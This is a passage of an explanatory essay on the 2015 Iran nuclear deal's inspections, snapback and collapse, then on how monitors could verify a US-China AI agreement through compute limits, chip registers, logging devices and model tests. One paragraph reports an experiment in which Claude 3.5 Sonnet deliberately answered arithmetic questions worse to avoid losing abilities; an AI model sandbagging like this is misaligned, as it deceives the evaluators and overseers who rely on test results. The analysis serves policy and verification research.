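| Centrifuges at Natanz, the main plant | 5,060 of the oldest type, the IR-1 | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | At most 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas, or about 203 kg of uranium | 15 years |
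| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | At most 1,044 centrifuges and no uranium | 15 years |
| Reprocessing of used fuel | None, except for medical and industrial isotopes | 15 years |
| Centrifuge rotors and bellows | IAEA monitoring | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitoring | 25 years |

Iran had to cut back its nuclear programme before it received any of the main sanctions relief. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the IAEA certified that Iran had eliminated 98 per cent of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of the total. Iran also took out the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have made plutonium. Sanctions relief began on 16 January 2016, the day the agency confirmed these steps. The deal let Iran store the centrifuges at Natanz under IAEA monitoring instead of destroying them, so Iran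 could get them back if the deal failed.

### Following the uranium from the mine

Under ordinary safeguards, inspectors mostly visit the sites a country has declared. The cases of Iraq and North Korea showed in the early 1990s how little these visits reveal about undeclared sites, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that countries can choose to accept. Countries that accept it must report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and centrifuge manufacturing, and let inspectors visit places outside the declared sites, usually at 24 hours' notice. Iran applied a protocol from 2003 to 2006 without ratifying it. Under the 2015 deal, it applied the protocol again and promised to seek ratification within about eight years.

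The deal also gave inspectors daily access to Natanz, instruments that measured enrichment continuously, and seals that reported electronically if anyone broke them. Inspectors counted rotor tubes, the spinning part of a centrifuge, and followed uranium from the ore plants onwards, so a secret enrichment plant would have needed a secret supply of both tubes and uranium.

Inspectors who suspected an undeclared site could ask to enter it. If they and Iran could not settle the matter within 14 days, a commission of the eight participants had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more to do it. A decision needed five votes. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU together had five, so Iran could not block a decision even with Russian and Chinese support.

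Critics said 24 days would give Iran time to clean up a site. The objection was fair for work that involves no nuclear material, such as computer modelling of a warhead, but uranium is harder to hide. In 2019 inspectors found traces of it at Turquzabad, a warehouse near Tehran that Iran had emptied the year before.

### A veto turned round

Any permanent member of the Security Council (the United States, Britain, France, Russia or China) can veto a resolution, which normally protects a violator that one of them supports. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions, so the negotiators wrote a procedure called snapback that would restore the old sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

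1. A participant complains to the commission, which has 15 days to settle the matter.
2. Foreign ministers may take another 15 days, and a three-member advisory board can give a non-binding opinion in the same period.
3. The commission has up to five days to consider that opinion.
4. If the complaining government is still dissatisfied and considers the problem "significant non-performance", it can notify the Security Council.
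5. The Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If none passes within 30 days of the notification, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time.

Because the vote is on continuing the relief, a veto brings the sanctions back. Britain, for example, could complain and then veto the resolution, and Russia and China could not stop it. The whole process takes 65 days unless the participants agree to extend the early stages. Snapback largely removed one problem in the worked example, that a payer might detect a violation and fail to act.

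Snapback was poorly suited to small breaches, though. Iran stated in the deal that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so using snapback over a minor violation would probably have ended the nuclear limits altogether. The complaining government also didn't need a finding from the inspectors to use it. Iran had no equivalent way to penalize the other side. If the United States broke its promises, Iran could only complain and then reduce its own compliance under the deal.

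### What the relief was worth

The EU lifted its ban on Iranian oil and let Iranian banks back into the messaging system for international payments. The United States stopped penalising foreign companies for dealing with Iran's banks, oil industry and ports. It kept its embargo on most trade between Americans and Iran, with exceptions for airliners, carpets and food. The Security Council ended its earlier sanctions but kept restrictions on arms sales for five years and on missile technology for eight.

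Many companies stayed away from Iran. Payments in dollars usually pass through American banks, which were still barred from most Iranian business. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed to pay $8.9 billion for breaking American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. A European bank risked losing far more in the United States than it could earn in Iran. In April 2016 the governor of Iran's central bank, Valiollah Seif, said that his country had gained "almost nothing". Airbus delivered three of the 100 aircraft that Iran ordered.

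Seif's complaint was too sweeping, because Iran's crude exports roughly doubled and its economy grew by more than 12 per cent in the year from March 2016. But most of that growth came from oil, while investment and banking recovered slowly. The deal's wording contributed to the disappointment. Iran's partners had promised to remove legal barriers but not to deliver a specific volume of trade, whereas North Korea had been promised a set tonnage of fuel. The United States was to make "best efforts in good faith" to let Iran enjoy the full benefit.

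Snapback itself may have discouraged investors. It protected existing contracts from retroactive UN penalties, but a company planning a 20-year gas project still had to consider that sanctions might return within months. Governments have more leverage when they can withdraw relief quickly, but this also makes the relief less valuable to the country receiving it.

### The payer leaves

The IAEA's quarterly reports showed Iran keeping to the main limits. In 2016 its stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, twice went slightly over the agreed 130 tonnes, and Iran shipped the excess abroad. The participants dealt with this without involving the Security Council.

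President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. He objected to its expiry dates, its lack of limits on missiles, and Iran's support for armed groups across the Middle East, which the deal had not covered. American sanctions returned in August and November and again applied to foreign companies. The French oil company Total gave up a gas project worth several billion dollars, and Iran's oil exports eventually fell to a few hundred thousand barrels a day.

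The European governments wanted to keep giving Iran the economic benefits of the deal but could not, because those benefits depended on thousands of private companies, most of which complied with the American sanctions. The governments forbade EU companies to comply, but this did little to persuade firms that valued the American market more than Iran's. In 2019 Britain, France and Germany opened a trading channel called INSTEX to avoid dollar payments. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before they closed it.

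If the payer may leave the deal regardless of what the recipient does, the reward is a weaker incentive even before the payer leaves. In the worked example, if the payer has a chance q of leaving in any year, the recipient values next year at δ(1 − q) instead of δ, because next year's reward depends on the deal surviving. With the earlier numbers (an agreement and a reward each worth 2 a year, a gain of 10 from cheating, a 30 per cent chance of detection and δ of 0.9), the deal fails once q is above about 0.8 per cent. If q is 10 per cent, the reward has to rise from 2 to about 5.8. American presidents face an election every four years, and the 2015 deal was a political commitment that the Senate had never approved, so 10 per cent is hardly extreme.

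### Breaches in stages

Iran complied for another year while it waited for the Europeans to make up for the lost trade. It then began to break the limits one at a time, announcing each step in advance and saying it would reverse the steps if the relief returned. It passed the stockpile limit on 1 July 2019 and the enrichment limit a week later. That November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, and in January 2020 it said it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuge numbers.

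Inspectors were still working in Iran, so the world could follow all of this. The IAEA figures below for 2021 onwards are estimates, because inspectors could no longer fully verify the total.

| Date | Enriched uranium, all levels (kg) | Highest level being produced | Uranium at up to 60 per cent (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | Under 203 | 3.67 per cent | 0 |
| November 2019 | 372 | 4.5 per cent | 0 |
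| February 2021 | 2,968 | 20 per cent | 0 |
| October 2022 | 3,674 | 60 per cent | 62 |
| October 2023 | 4,487 | 60 per cent | 128 |
| October 2024 | 6,604 | 60 per cent | 182 |
| 13 June 2025 | 9,875 | 60 per cent | 441 |

Two attacks, both widely attributed to Israel, came before the biggest increases in enrichment. After a remote-controlled machine gun killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20 per cent and less access for inspectors. Iran began enriching to 60 per cent in April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz.

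On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. Cameras kept recording at first, but Iran held the footage and promised to hand it over only if the United States lifted its sanctions. In June 2022 Iran removed the equipment, after the IAEA's board criticised it over undeclared sites. The IAEA (2025) says it can never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges and rotors, or how much uranium ore concentrate, Iran made.

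Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants, but Iran had barred several experienced inspectors and had not readmitted them as of June 2024, according to UN News' *Iran's uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024).

President Biden's negotiators tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022. Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would withdraw from it again, which Biden could not give. A treaty would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and even treaties usually let their parties withdraw. The talks also stalled over the IAEA's investigation of the undeclared sites.

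### From a finding to a war

Trump opened new talks with Iran in April 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its permanent safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain uranium traces and activities at several undeclared places, not its breaches of the 2015 limits.

Israel attacked the next day, and the two countries fought for 12 days. On 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, where Iran stored much of its most enriched uranium. The IAEA pulled its inspectors out for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

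Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August. Their right to restore sanctions was due to expire with the Council's resolution on 18 October. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but they judged its response inadequate. On 19 September only four of the 15 Council members voted for a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, so it failed without a veto. The old sanctions returned on 28 September, along with a UN demand that Iran stop all enrichment.

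The United States had tried the same thing in 2020. Most of the Council refused to recognise its complaint, arguing that a country that had left the deal could not use its procedures.

Snapback worked as designed in 2025, restoring UN sanctions on Iran without giving China a chance to veto them, but Russia and China called the restored sanctions void. Governments have to enforce UN sanctions themselves, and snapback had no way to make China, which was buying most of Iran's oil exports, do so. American sanctions had also been in force for seven years by then, so Iran had much less sanctions relief left to lose.

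### What inspectors can see now

On 9 September 2025, during the snapback countdown, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for restarting inspections. *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* (Massoud, 2025) reports that inspectors returned to some undamaged sites that autumn, but not to the three the United States had bombed. In November the IAEA board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

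Iran and the United States resumed talks in Oman on 6 February 2026. *Trump confirms more talks with Iran as Tehran stands firm* (Ebrahim and Salem, 2026) reports that Iran offered assurances that its enrichment would be peaceful. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, attended two further rounds in Geneva to advise on verification. On 28 February, two days after the second Geneva round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

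According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had visited only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities since the February attacks, the Bushehr power station, at the start of June. They did not know exactly where one of the four declared enrichment plants was. Iran had named it shortly before the 2025 war, which began before they could inspect it. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

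Iran's missing uranium stock includes 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. How much survived the bombing is uncertain, though the IAEA believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

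On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto new measures. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

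Inspectors visited Bushehr again that month, but nowhere else. In a report on 13 November, Grossi wrote that the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. This reflects missing evidence and does not show that Iran has diverted anything. He suggested that Iran take gradual technical steps towards readmitting inspectors, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Two days later Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and the United States had met Iran's demands (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

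Iran also says that its enemies have used inspections as cover for attacks. Grossi denies that IAEA reports led to the strikes, and Israel and the United States have plenty of intelligence of their own. But Iran can now point to the sequence of events in June 2025 to support its argument, which resembles Iraq's fear of inspectors in the 1990s. In November 2026 the State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, Iran said the offer could tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi had to promise that inspectors would protect confidential information.

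### Talks without a deal

The heaviest fighting of 2026 wound down in April. A draft agreement in late May would have extended the ceasefire by 60 days, reopened the Strait of Hormuz, and gradually lifted an American naval blockade. AP's *Trump meets with aides to determine whether to move forward* reports that the draft would also have let Iran sell more oil and left the details of the nuclear programme for later talks. Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, said he had "no trust in guarantees or words" and would take no step before the other side acted. The two governments signed a memorandum in mid-June, but within three weeks they were exchanging strikes again, according to the Russian magazine Profile (2026).

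Qatar was passing a draft between the United States and Iran in November. According to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, Washington reportedly wanted Iran to dilute its enriched uranium or send it abroad, and seemed to be considering relief on oil sales and frozen funds. On 22 November Trump said he was inclined to resume strikes after the New Year if there was no agreement (JNS, *Trump signals renewed Iran strikes after New Year if no deal reached*, 2026). On 1 December he told reporters that the United States was not looking for a deal and no longer thought it needed one.

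### Did the expiry dates make the deal weak?

Iran could have complied fully with the deal and still expanded enrichment legally as the limits ended, so a government that wanted a bomb could have waited instead of cheating. President Obama conceded in 2015 that after about 13 years, advanced centrifuges might cut the time Iran needed to make material for a bomb almost to zero.

Defenders of the deal replied that inspectors would stay. The deal provided for monitoring of centrifuge parts until 2036 and uranium ore until 2041, and Iran's promise never to build a nuclear weapon had no end date. Defenders also doubted that Iran would have accepted permanent limits, which no other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had agreed to in this form.

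The penalty was also set to expire before the limits did, a less noticed weakness. Snapback was to end in October 2025, but the caps on the stockpile and enrichment level ran to January 2031. For those five years, Russia or China could have vetoed a UN response to a breach.

The expiry dates did not cause the deal's collapse, however. None of the limits in the table had ended when the United States left, and even in December 2026 the most important ones would have had four years to run. Trump now wants an agreement that would last even under an incompetent successor, according to HuffPost Greece (2026). Iran's negotiators asked Biden for much the same assurance because the United States had already left the 2015 deal.

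### Did pressure achieve more?

In 2018 the Trump administration demanded that Iran end enrichment entirely, limit its missiles and stop arming its allies. The sanctions badly damaged Iran's economy and left it less to spend abroad, but Iran agreed to none of these demands. Under the deal, Iran's enriched uranium stockpile was too small for one bomb, and it would have needed about a year to produce enough material. By 2024 American officials estimated that it would need only one or two weeks.

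Sanctions without a deal limited Iran's nuclear programme less than the deal did. Iran had already far exceeded the deal's stockpile limit at the height of Trump's first pressure campaign, and had begun enriching uranium to 20 per cent before he left office. Supporters of the pressure reasonably object to blaming sanctions for all of Iran's enriched uranium, since most of the 60 per cent material dates from Biden's presidency, when Iran's oil sales recovered and enforcement was looser.

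The bombing is harder to compare with the deal. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three main enrichment plants, which the deal had left standing, and Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no sign of Iran trying to rebuild them. Iran's capacity to enrich may well be lower than the deal allowed. But inspectors who once went to Iranian sites almost daily cannot say where the uranium is, and they have not seen the workshops that make centrifuges since February 2021. A small hidden plant could enrich the 60 per cent material to weapons grade with far fewer centrifuges than Natanz held, and it would be hard to find by satellite.

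## What monitors could check in an agreement on AI

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to anything like the inspections Iran accepted in 2015. They held their first dialogue on the subject in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

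The channel could help if AI agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure and the first country's government needed to explain that it had not ordered an attack. But the two governments did not publicly define what counts as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that people involved on the Chinese side wanted the November round to settle which incidents each country must report, how quickly, and what would happen if it failed to.

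It is unclear whether that round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* in The Straits Times reports no major breakthrough. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the formal dialogue. By early December neither government appeared to have confirmed that it happened or published a result.

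The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television, but it was not in any written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard because the evidence is inside military command systems, and because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within a second has technically taken part.

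### From a goal to a checkable claim

Rules for developers are more promising for monitors to check. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The two countries could, for example, agree to ban training runs above a stated amount of compute without prior safety tests.

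Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The work consists of a vast number of simple arithmetical operations, which can be counted. California's 2025 law on frontier AI draws its line at 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes

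10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 90 days, a developer needs some 32,000 chips, which draw around 45 megawatts with their cooling and other equipment. A developer willing to wait a year needs only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, and fewer of the newest chips. A data centre of that size is easy to overlook. At a threshold ten times higher, even the patient developer needs a site of about 110 megawatts, but the rule then leaves more models untested.

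The wording of a training limit matters as much as the number. If the limit applies to each run separately, a developer can stop just below it and start a "new" run from the same weights, so the rule should count all the training behind a model, wherever it took place. Requiring "prior" testing is also awkward, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A workable version would make the developer pause shortly before the limit, submit the partly trained model for testing, and continue only if it passes.

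Monitors would then have four claims to check:

- Each country has declared every site with enough chips to matter.
- Those sites did only the work they declared.
- Every model that crossed the line had its tests first.
- The tests were good enough to find the dangers they were looking for.

The first two repeat the IAEA's task of establishing that a declaration is complete and correct. No single method covers all four.

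| Method | What it shows | How ready it is | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are and roughly how much power they use | In use | Little that outsiders cannot already see |
| Chip records | How many chips each buyer received | Companies keep records, but there is no shared register | Customers and a country's total capacity |
| Data-centre inspection | The number and type of chips on site | Possible now, with consent | Layout, security and customers |
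| Devices that log computation | How much work the chips did, and when | Parts exist, but none has proved itself against a hostile state | Possible routes for spying or sabotage |
| Secure re-running of sampled work | Whether the declared work matches the real work | Research stage | Weights and training data, if the security fails |
| Model evaluations | Some of what a model can do | In use, but immature | Dangerous abilities and trade secrets |
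| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false declarations | Legal protection in some places | Secrets unrelated to the agreement |

### Finding the chips

Satellites can photograph a large data centre's substations, cooling equipment and months of construction without anyone's permission. But the same building can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and the two uses look alike from above. Electricity meters can reveal a little more, because thousands of chips working in step on a training run can make a site's power use jump by tens of megawatts. These jumps strain the grid, though, so operators have good reasons to smooth them out, and a steady reading doesn't rule out a training run.

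Records of chip sales could help monitors find the smaller sites. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them, so the chip manufacturers could keep a register that tracks each chip by serial number after it leaves the factory. The register's accuracy would depend on controls on resale. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips, according to *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (News, 2026). By then the United States had been restricting exports to China for four years and had good reason to track the chips.

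A register would also miss chips made in China unless Chinese manufacturers reported their output as openly as Nvidia. Alibaba says it is training its next model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. American export controls have encouraged Chinese manufacturers to build a separate industry, but have given them no reason to open it to foreign auditors.

Ownership is also a poor guide to who is using a chip. Chinese companies have rented American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, as WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* describes, and the United States tightened its rules on this in November. A register would correctly list the owner of those chips but would not show who was training what on them, so monitors would also need the rental records.

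Monitors can also use a chip's response time to help verify its location. A server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the chip at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. A slower reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network may be slow. The method works only while the key stays in the chip, and it can show which country the chip is in without revealing the building.

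On-site inspectors can count chips and compare them with a declared list, as INF inspectors did with missiles. This requires no new technology, but it would show a rival how the country's most valuable computers are laid out, guarded and connected. Coe and Vaynman attribute the rarity of arms control to this kind of exposure. Their explanation applies with some force to AI, because the same data centre may serve a hospital, a bank and an army.

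### Finding out what the chips did

Counting chips does not show monitors what the chips have been used for. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check this.

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The fingerprint, called a hash, is a short code calculated from the weights. Any change to the weights produces a different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the weights.
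2. Inspectors collect these records from a random sample of chips.
3. The developer matches each fingerprint to a declared training run and supplies the run's data, settings and intermediate weights.
4. The inspectors repeat parts of the run and check that they get the same weights.

Repeating the whole run would double its cost, but a sample is enough to catch large lies. Suppose a developer divides its record of a run into 10,000 segments and falsifies 5 per cent of them. If inspectors re-run 60 segments chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is

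1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 per cent,

for 0.6 per cent of the original computing cost. If only one segment in a thousand is false, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. As with New START's warhead inspections, sampling catches large deceptions far better than small ones.

Inspectors face two practical problems in repeating a computation to check it. Large computers add numbers in slightly different orders each time, so even an honest repetition does not match the original exactly, and the inspectors have to decide how much difference to accept. They also need a place to do the work, because a developer will not send its weights to a rival's computers and the rival will not trust results produced on the developer's. They would have to use a small shared data centre that both sides trust, with hardware each side has examined and no connection to the outside.

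The logging devices are harder to protect than most security equipment, because whoever has the strongest motive to tamper with them may own the building. Current AI chips have protected areas meant to keep a customer's data from the data-centre operator. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access and cheap equipment broke protections of this kind in current server processors. Devices used to monitor a treaty would need tamper-evident cases and regular visits from inspectors, much like the IAEA's seals.

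Devices outside the chip avoid some of these problems. A monitor on the network cables could measure traffic between chips, which is usually heavier in training than in answering customers' queries. Either side could build and examine the monitor without redesigning the chip. However, it would reveal less than a device inside the chip, and operators might be able to disguise one kind of work as the other.

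China is likely to suspect any American-designed device. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied there were any. A device that can report on a chip could perhaps also be used to switch it off. Proving that a device does only what the treaty allows may mean revealing how it works, as Vaynman noted of monitoring tools in general.

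### Testing the model and asking the staff

If the rule requires tests, inspectors need to confirm that the developer tested the right model. Comparing the fingerprint of the tested weights with the one recorded during training can help. It is less certain what the tests prove. Evaluators in Britain and the United States already test some models before release for abilities such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one may only mean that the evaluators asked in the wrong way.

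A model may also behave differently when its input suggests that it is being tested. In a 2024 experiment, Apollo Research, a British evaluation group, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet documents indicating that it would lose some of its abilities if it scored well in arithmetic. The model got more questions wrong as a result. The setting was artificial, but a treaty test would put a model in much the same position, because a model that performed too well would not be allowed to continue training. Governments also have their own reason to want a poor score.

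Staff can reveal what sensors are not set up to detect, including a project at an undeclared site. Thousands of people know something about a large training run, and California's law protects employees of AI companies who report catastrophic risks. That law would do little for someone on a secret military project in either country, who could face prosecution for espionage. Paying informants can also cast suspicion on inspectors. Iran used an American reward for nuclear information to argue that inspectors might spy, so an AI inspectorate would want to keep well away from any such scheme.

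### What the main proposals would do

Most methods that are ready today either give monitors too little information or expose too many secrets, and methods that would protect those secrets still need years of work. The main proposals differ largely in how they deal with this problem.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, work through three example policy goals. They accept that many of the ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, but argue that access can often replace them. For example, inspectors can work on site if no trustworthy logging device is available. This makes an agreement possible sooner, provided governments want it enough to open their data centres. Scher and Thiergart work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers advanced AI an extreme danger. A government that worries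 less about AI would be less willing to let inspectors in.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on equipment that protects secrets. It describes six largely independent layers: security features built into chips, two kinds of separate monitoring device, and three methods that rely on people, including whistleblower programmes. If one layer fails, another may still catch the violation. The paper acknowledges that much of the technology has yet to be built or tested by people trying to defeat it.

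Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six layers has a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation in a year, and that the chances are independent. Together they catch it with probability 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88 per cent. In the worked example at the start, 56 per cent was enough to sustain the deal without a reward. But if each layer also wrongly accuses an honest country once in 50 years, the six together do so about once in nine. Under the earlier assumption that any alarm ends the deal, the deal then fails without a reward despite the 88 per cent detection rate, so more layers help only if somebody checks an alarm before acting on it.

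It is also doubtful that the layers of monitoring are independent. A government hiding a project would probably plan to evade several at once, for instance by building an undeclared site with no monitoring devices and staffing it with people it trusts.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford Martin School report, considers several agreements that states might want and how each could be verified, on the grounds that a deal nobody can check may never be politically possible. Starting from specific agreements is useful because some are easier to monitor than others. A rule on the size of training runs, for example, is much easier to monitor than a ban on some use of a finished model, because anyone with a copy of the model could break the ban using only a few machines.

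In November 2026 a paper by American and Chinese authors sorted the verification options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. Judging by the labels, the parties would have to trust people with access in the first, evidence that can be checked mathematically or by computation in the second, and equipment in the third. Washington and Beijing might therefore prefer different methods even if both want to control AI, depending on which of the three they distrust least. The joint authorship shows that researchers from both countries can discuss verification in detail, but it commits neither government.

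### An inspectorate, and inspections nobody asks for

A proposal from Uppsala University would create an international AI inspectorate to run the checks. The inspectorate would be modelled partly on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the body preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban. Certain warning signs would trigger an inspection automatically, because states don't request challenge inspections themselves.

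Since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, any member has been able to demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspected state gets as little as 12 hours' notice and must let the team into the site within four and a half days of the team's arrival in the country. The state may cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to within 12 hours. As written, this is one of the strongest inspection rights in any treaty, but no member used it in the convention's first 25 years.

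No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention used its right to request a challenge inspection even over Syria, which joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. Syria's government had declared 27 sites. After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that there might be more than 100. Members evidently preferred almost any alternative to a formal challenge. They created special missions to investigate the attacks in Syria, and after the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, Britain invited the OPCW to take samples there.

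Governments are understandably cautious about demanding an inspection, because they have to accuse another government by name, may have to reveal how they learned of the site, and look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The accused government can also demand an inspection in return. The IAEA's special inspections have been little more successful, since North Korea refused the most important one. After Syria, it is hard to maintain that the unused right to demand chemical weapons inspections deters violators, although some diplomats would argue that an unused right can still deter because violators can't rely on its staying unused.

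The monitoring body for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs its sensors all the time and sends the data to members, so no one has to make an accusation before a test can be detected. The sensors picked up all six North Korean nuclear tests. An on-site inspection, though, requires 30 votes from a council of 51 and can happen only once the treaty is in force. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has not yet entered into force.

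Sensor readings could trigger inspections automatically, so that no government had to request them. For example, a team would visit if a declared data centre spent several days using much more power than it had reported. Like snapback, this would make action the default. It would also send inspectors to many sites that had done nothing wrong. With 200 data centres and a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm at each one every month, inspectors would make an average of 24 unnecessary trips a year. These visits would be tolerable if everyone treated them as routine, but they would badly damage trust if the news reported each one as an accusation.

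A trigger can only respond to sites that monitors already watch. Someone would still have to request an inspection of an undeclared building, which is what challenge inspections are for.

Annual inspection quotas are a simpler remedy, which the Uppsala argument tends to obscure. American and Russian inspectors used their New START visits routinely, partly because each side had a yearly allowance and did not have to explain why it chose a particular base. An AI agreement could also give each party a set number of data-centre visits each year, and keep triggered inspections for cases the quota misses.

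### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear weapons are an attractive comparison for AI because both depend on something scarce. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips that few factories can make. Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification concluded that, with the right preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying large AI projects would be reduced to a size that nuclear arms control had handled. The preparation he described is considerable, because states would need secure and affordable ways to inspect hardware and a partial verification system, already running, whose gaps they could close quickly once they had the will.

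Monitoring AI differs greatly from monitoring nuclear material or missiles, however. Uranium leaves traces, as it did at Turquzabad, but a finished computation leaves none once the operator deletes its records. Governments owned nearly all the missiles they counted, while private companies own most AI chips and use them for ordinary business. Inspectors looking for banned missiles could also ignore ordinary businesses, but AI inspectors have to examine the computers those businesses use.

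Chemical weapons are the better comparison on that last point. Many ordinary chemicals can also be used to make weapons, and before the pandemic the OPCW was inspecting about 240 private chemical plants a year under rules that protect commercial secrets. These inspections are evidence that a dual-use industry can be inspected, though they offer less reassurance about undeclared sites, as Syria showed. The comparison is also limited because a single chemical plant rarely holds its owner's entire competitive advantage, while an AI developer's site might.

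Software is easier to copy than anything chemical inspectors check. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a single large disk, and a server or two can run it. Once a developer has trained a banned model, inspectors cannot confirm that the developer has destroyed every copy. Proponents reply that the rule applies to training for this reason, since there is nothing to copy until a model is trained, and that using a model on a large scale still takes many chips. These points are sound, but a rule on training gives no protection against a stolen model or one that a company published before the agreement.

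The threshold will also become less effective as training methods improve. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, and the 8,000-chip site in the example would need only 800 chips. Supporters would lower the threshold to compensate, but each cut would bring more companies and smaller buildings under inspection. A compute rule is therefore better at delaying access to an ability by a few years than at preventing it permanently.

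Immature testing is a bigger problem for the fourth claim on the monitors' list than for the other three. Inspectors could confirm that a developer paused and submitted its model even if they could not agree on what a good result looked like. Bessent expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is a sensible start, since a treaty cannot require a test that neither side believes in. Still, a rule under which inspectors verify only the pause would mostly provide time and information.

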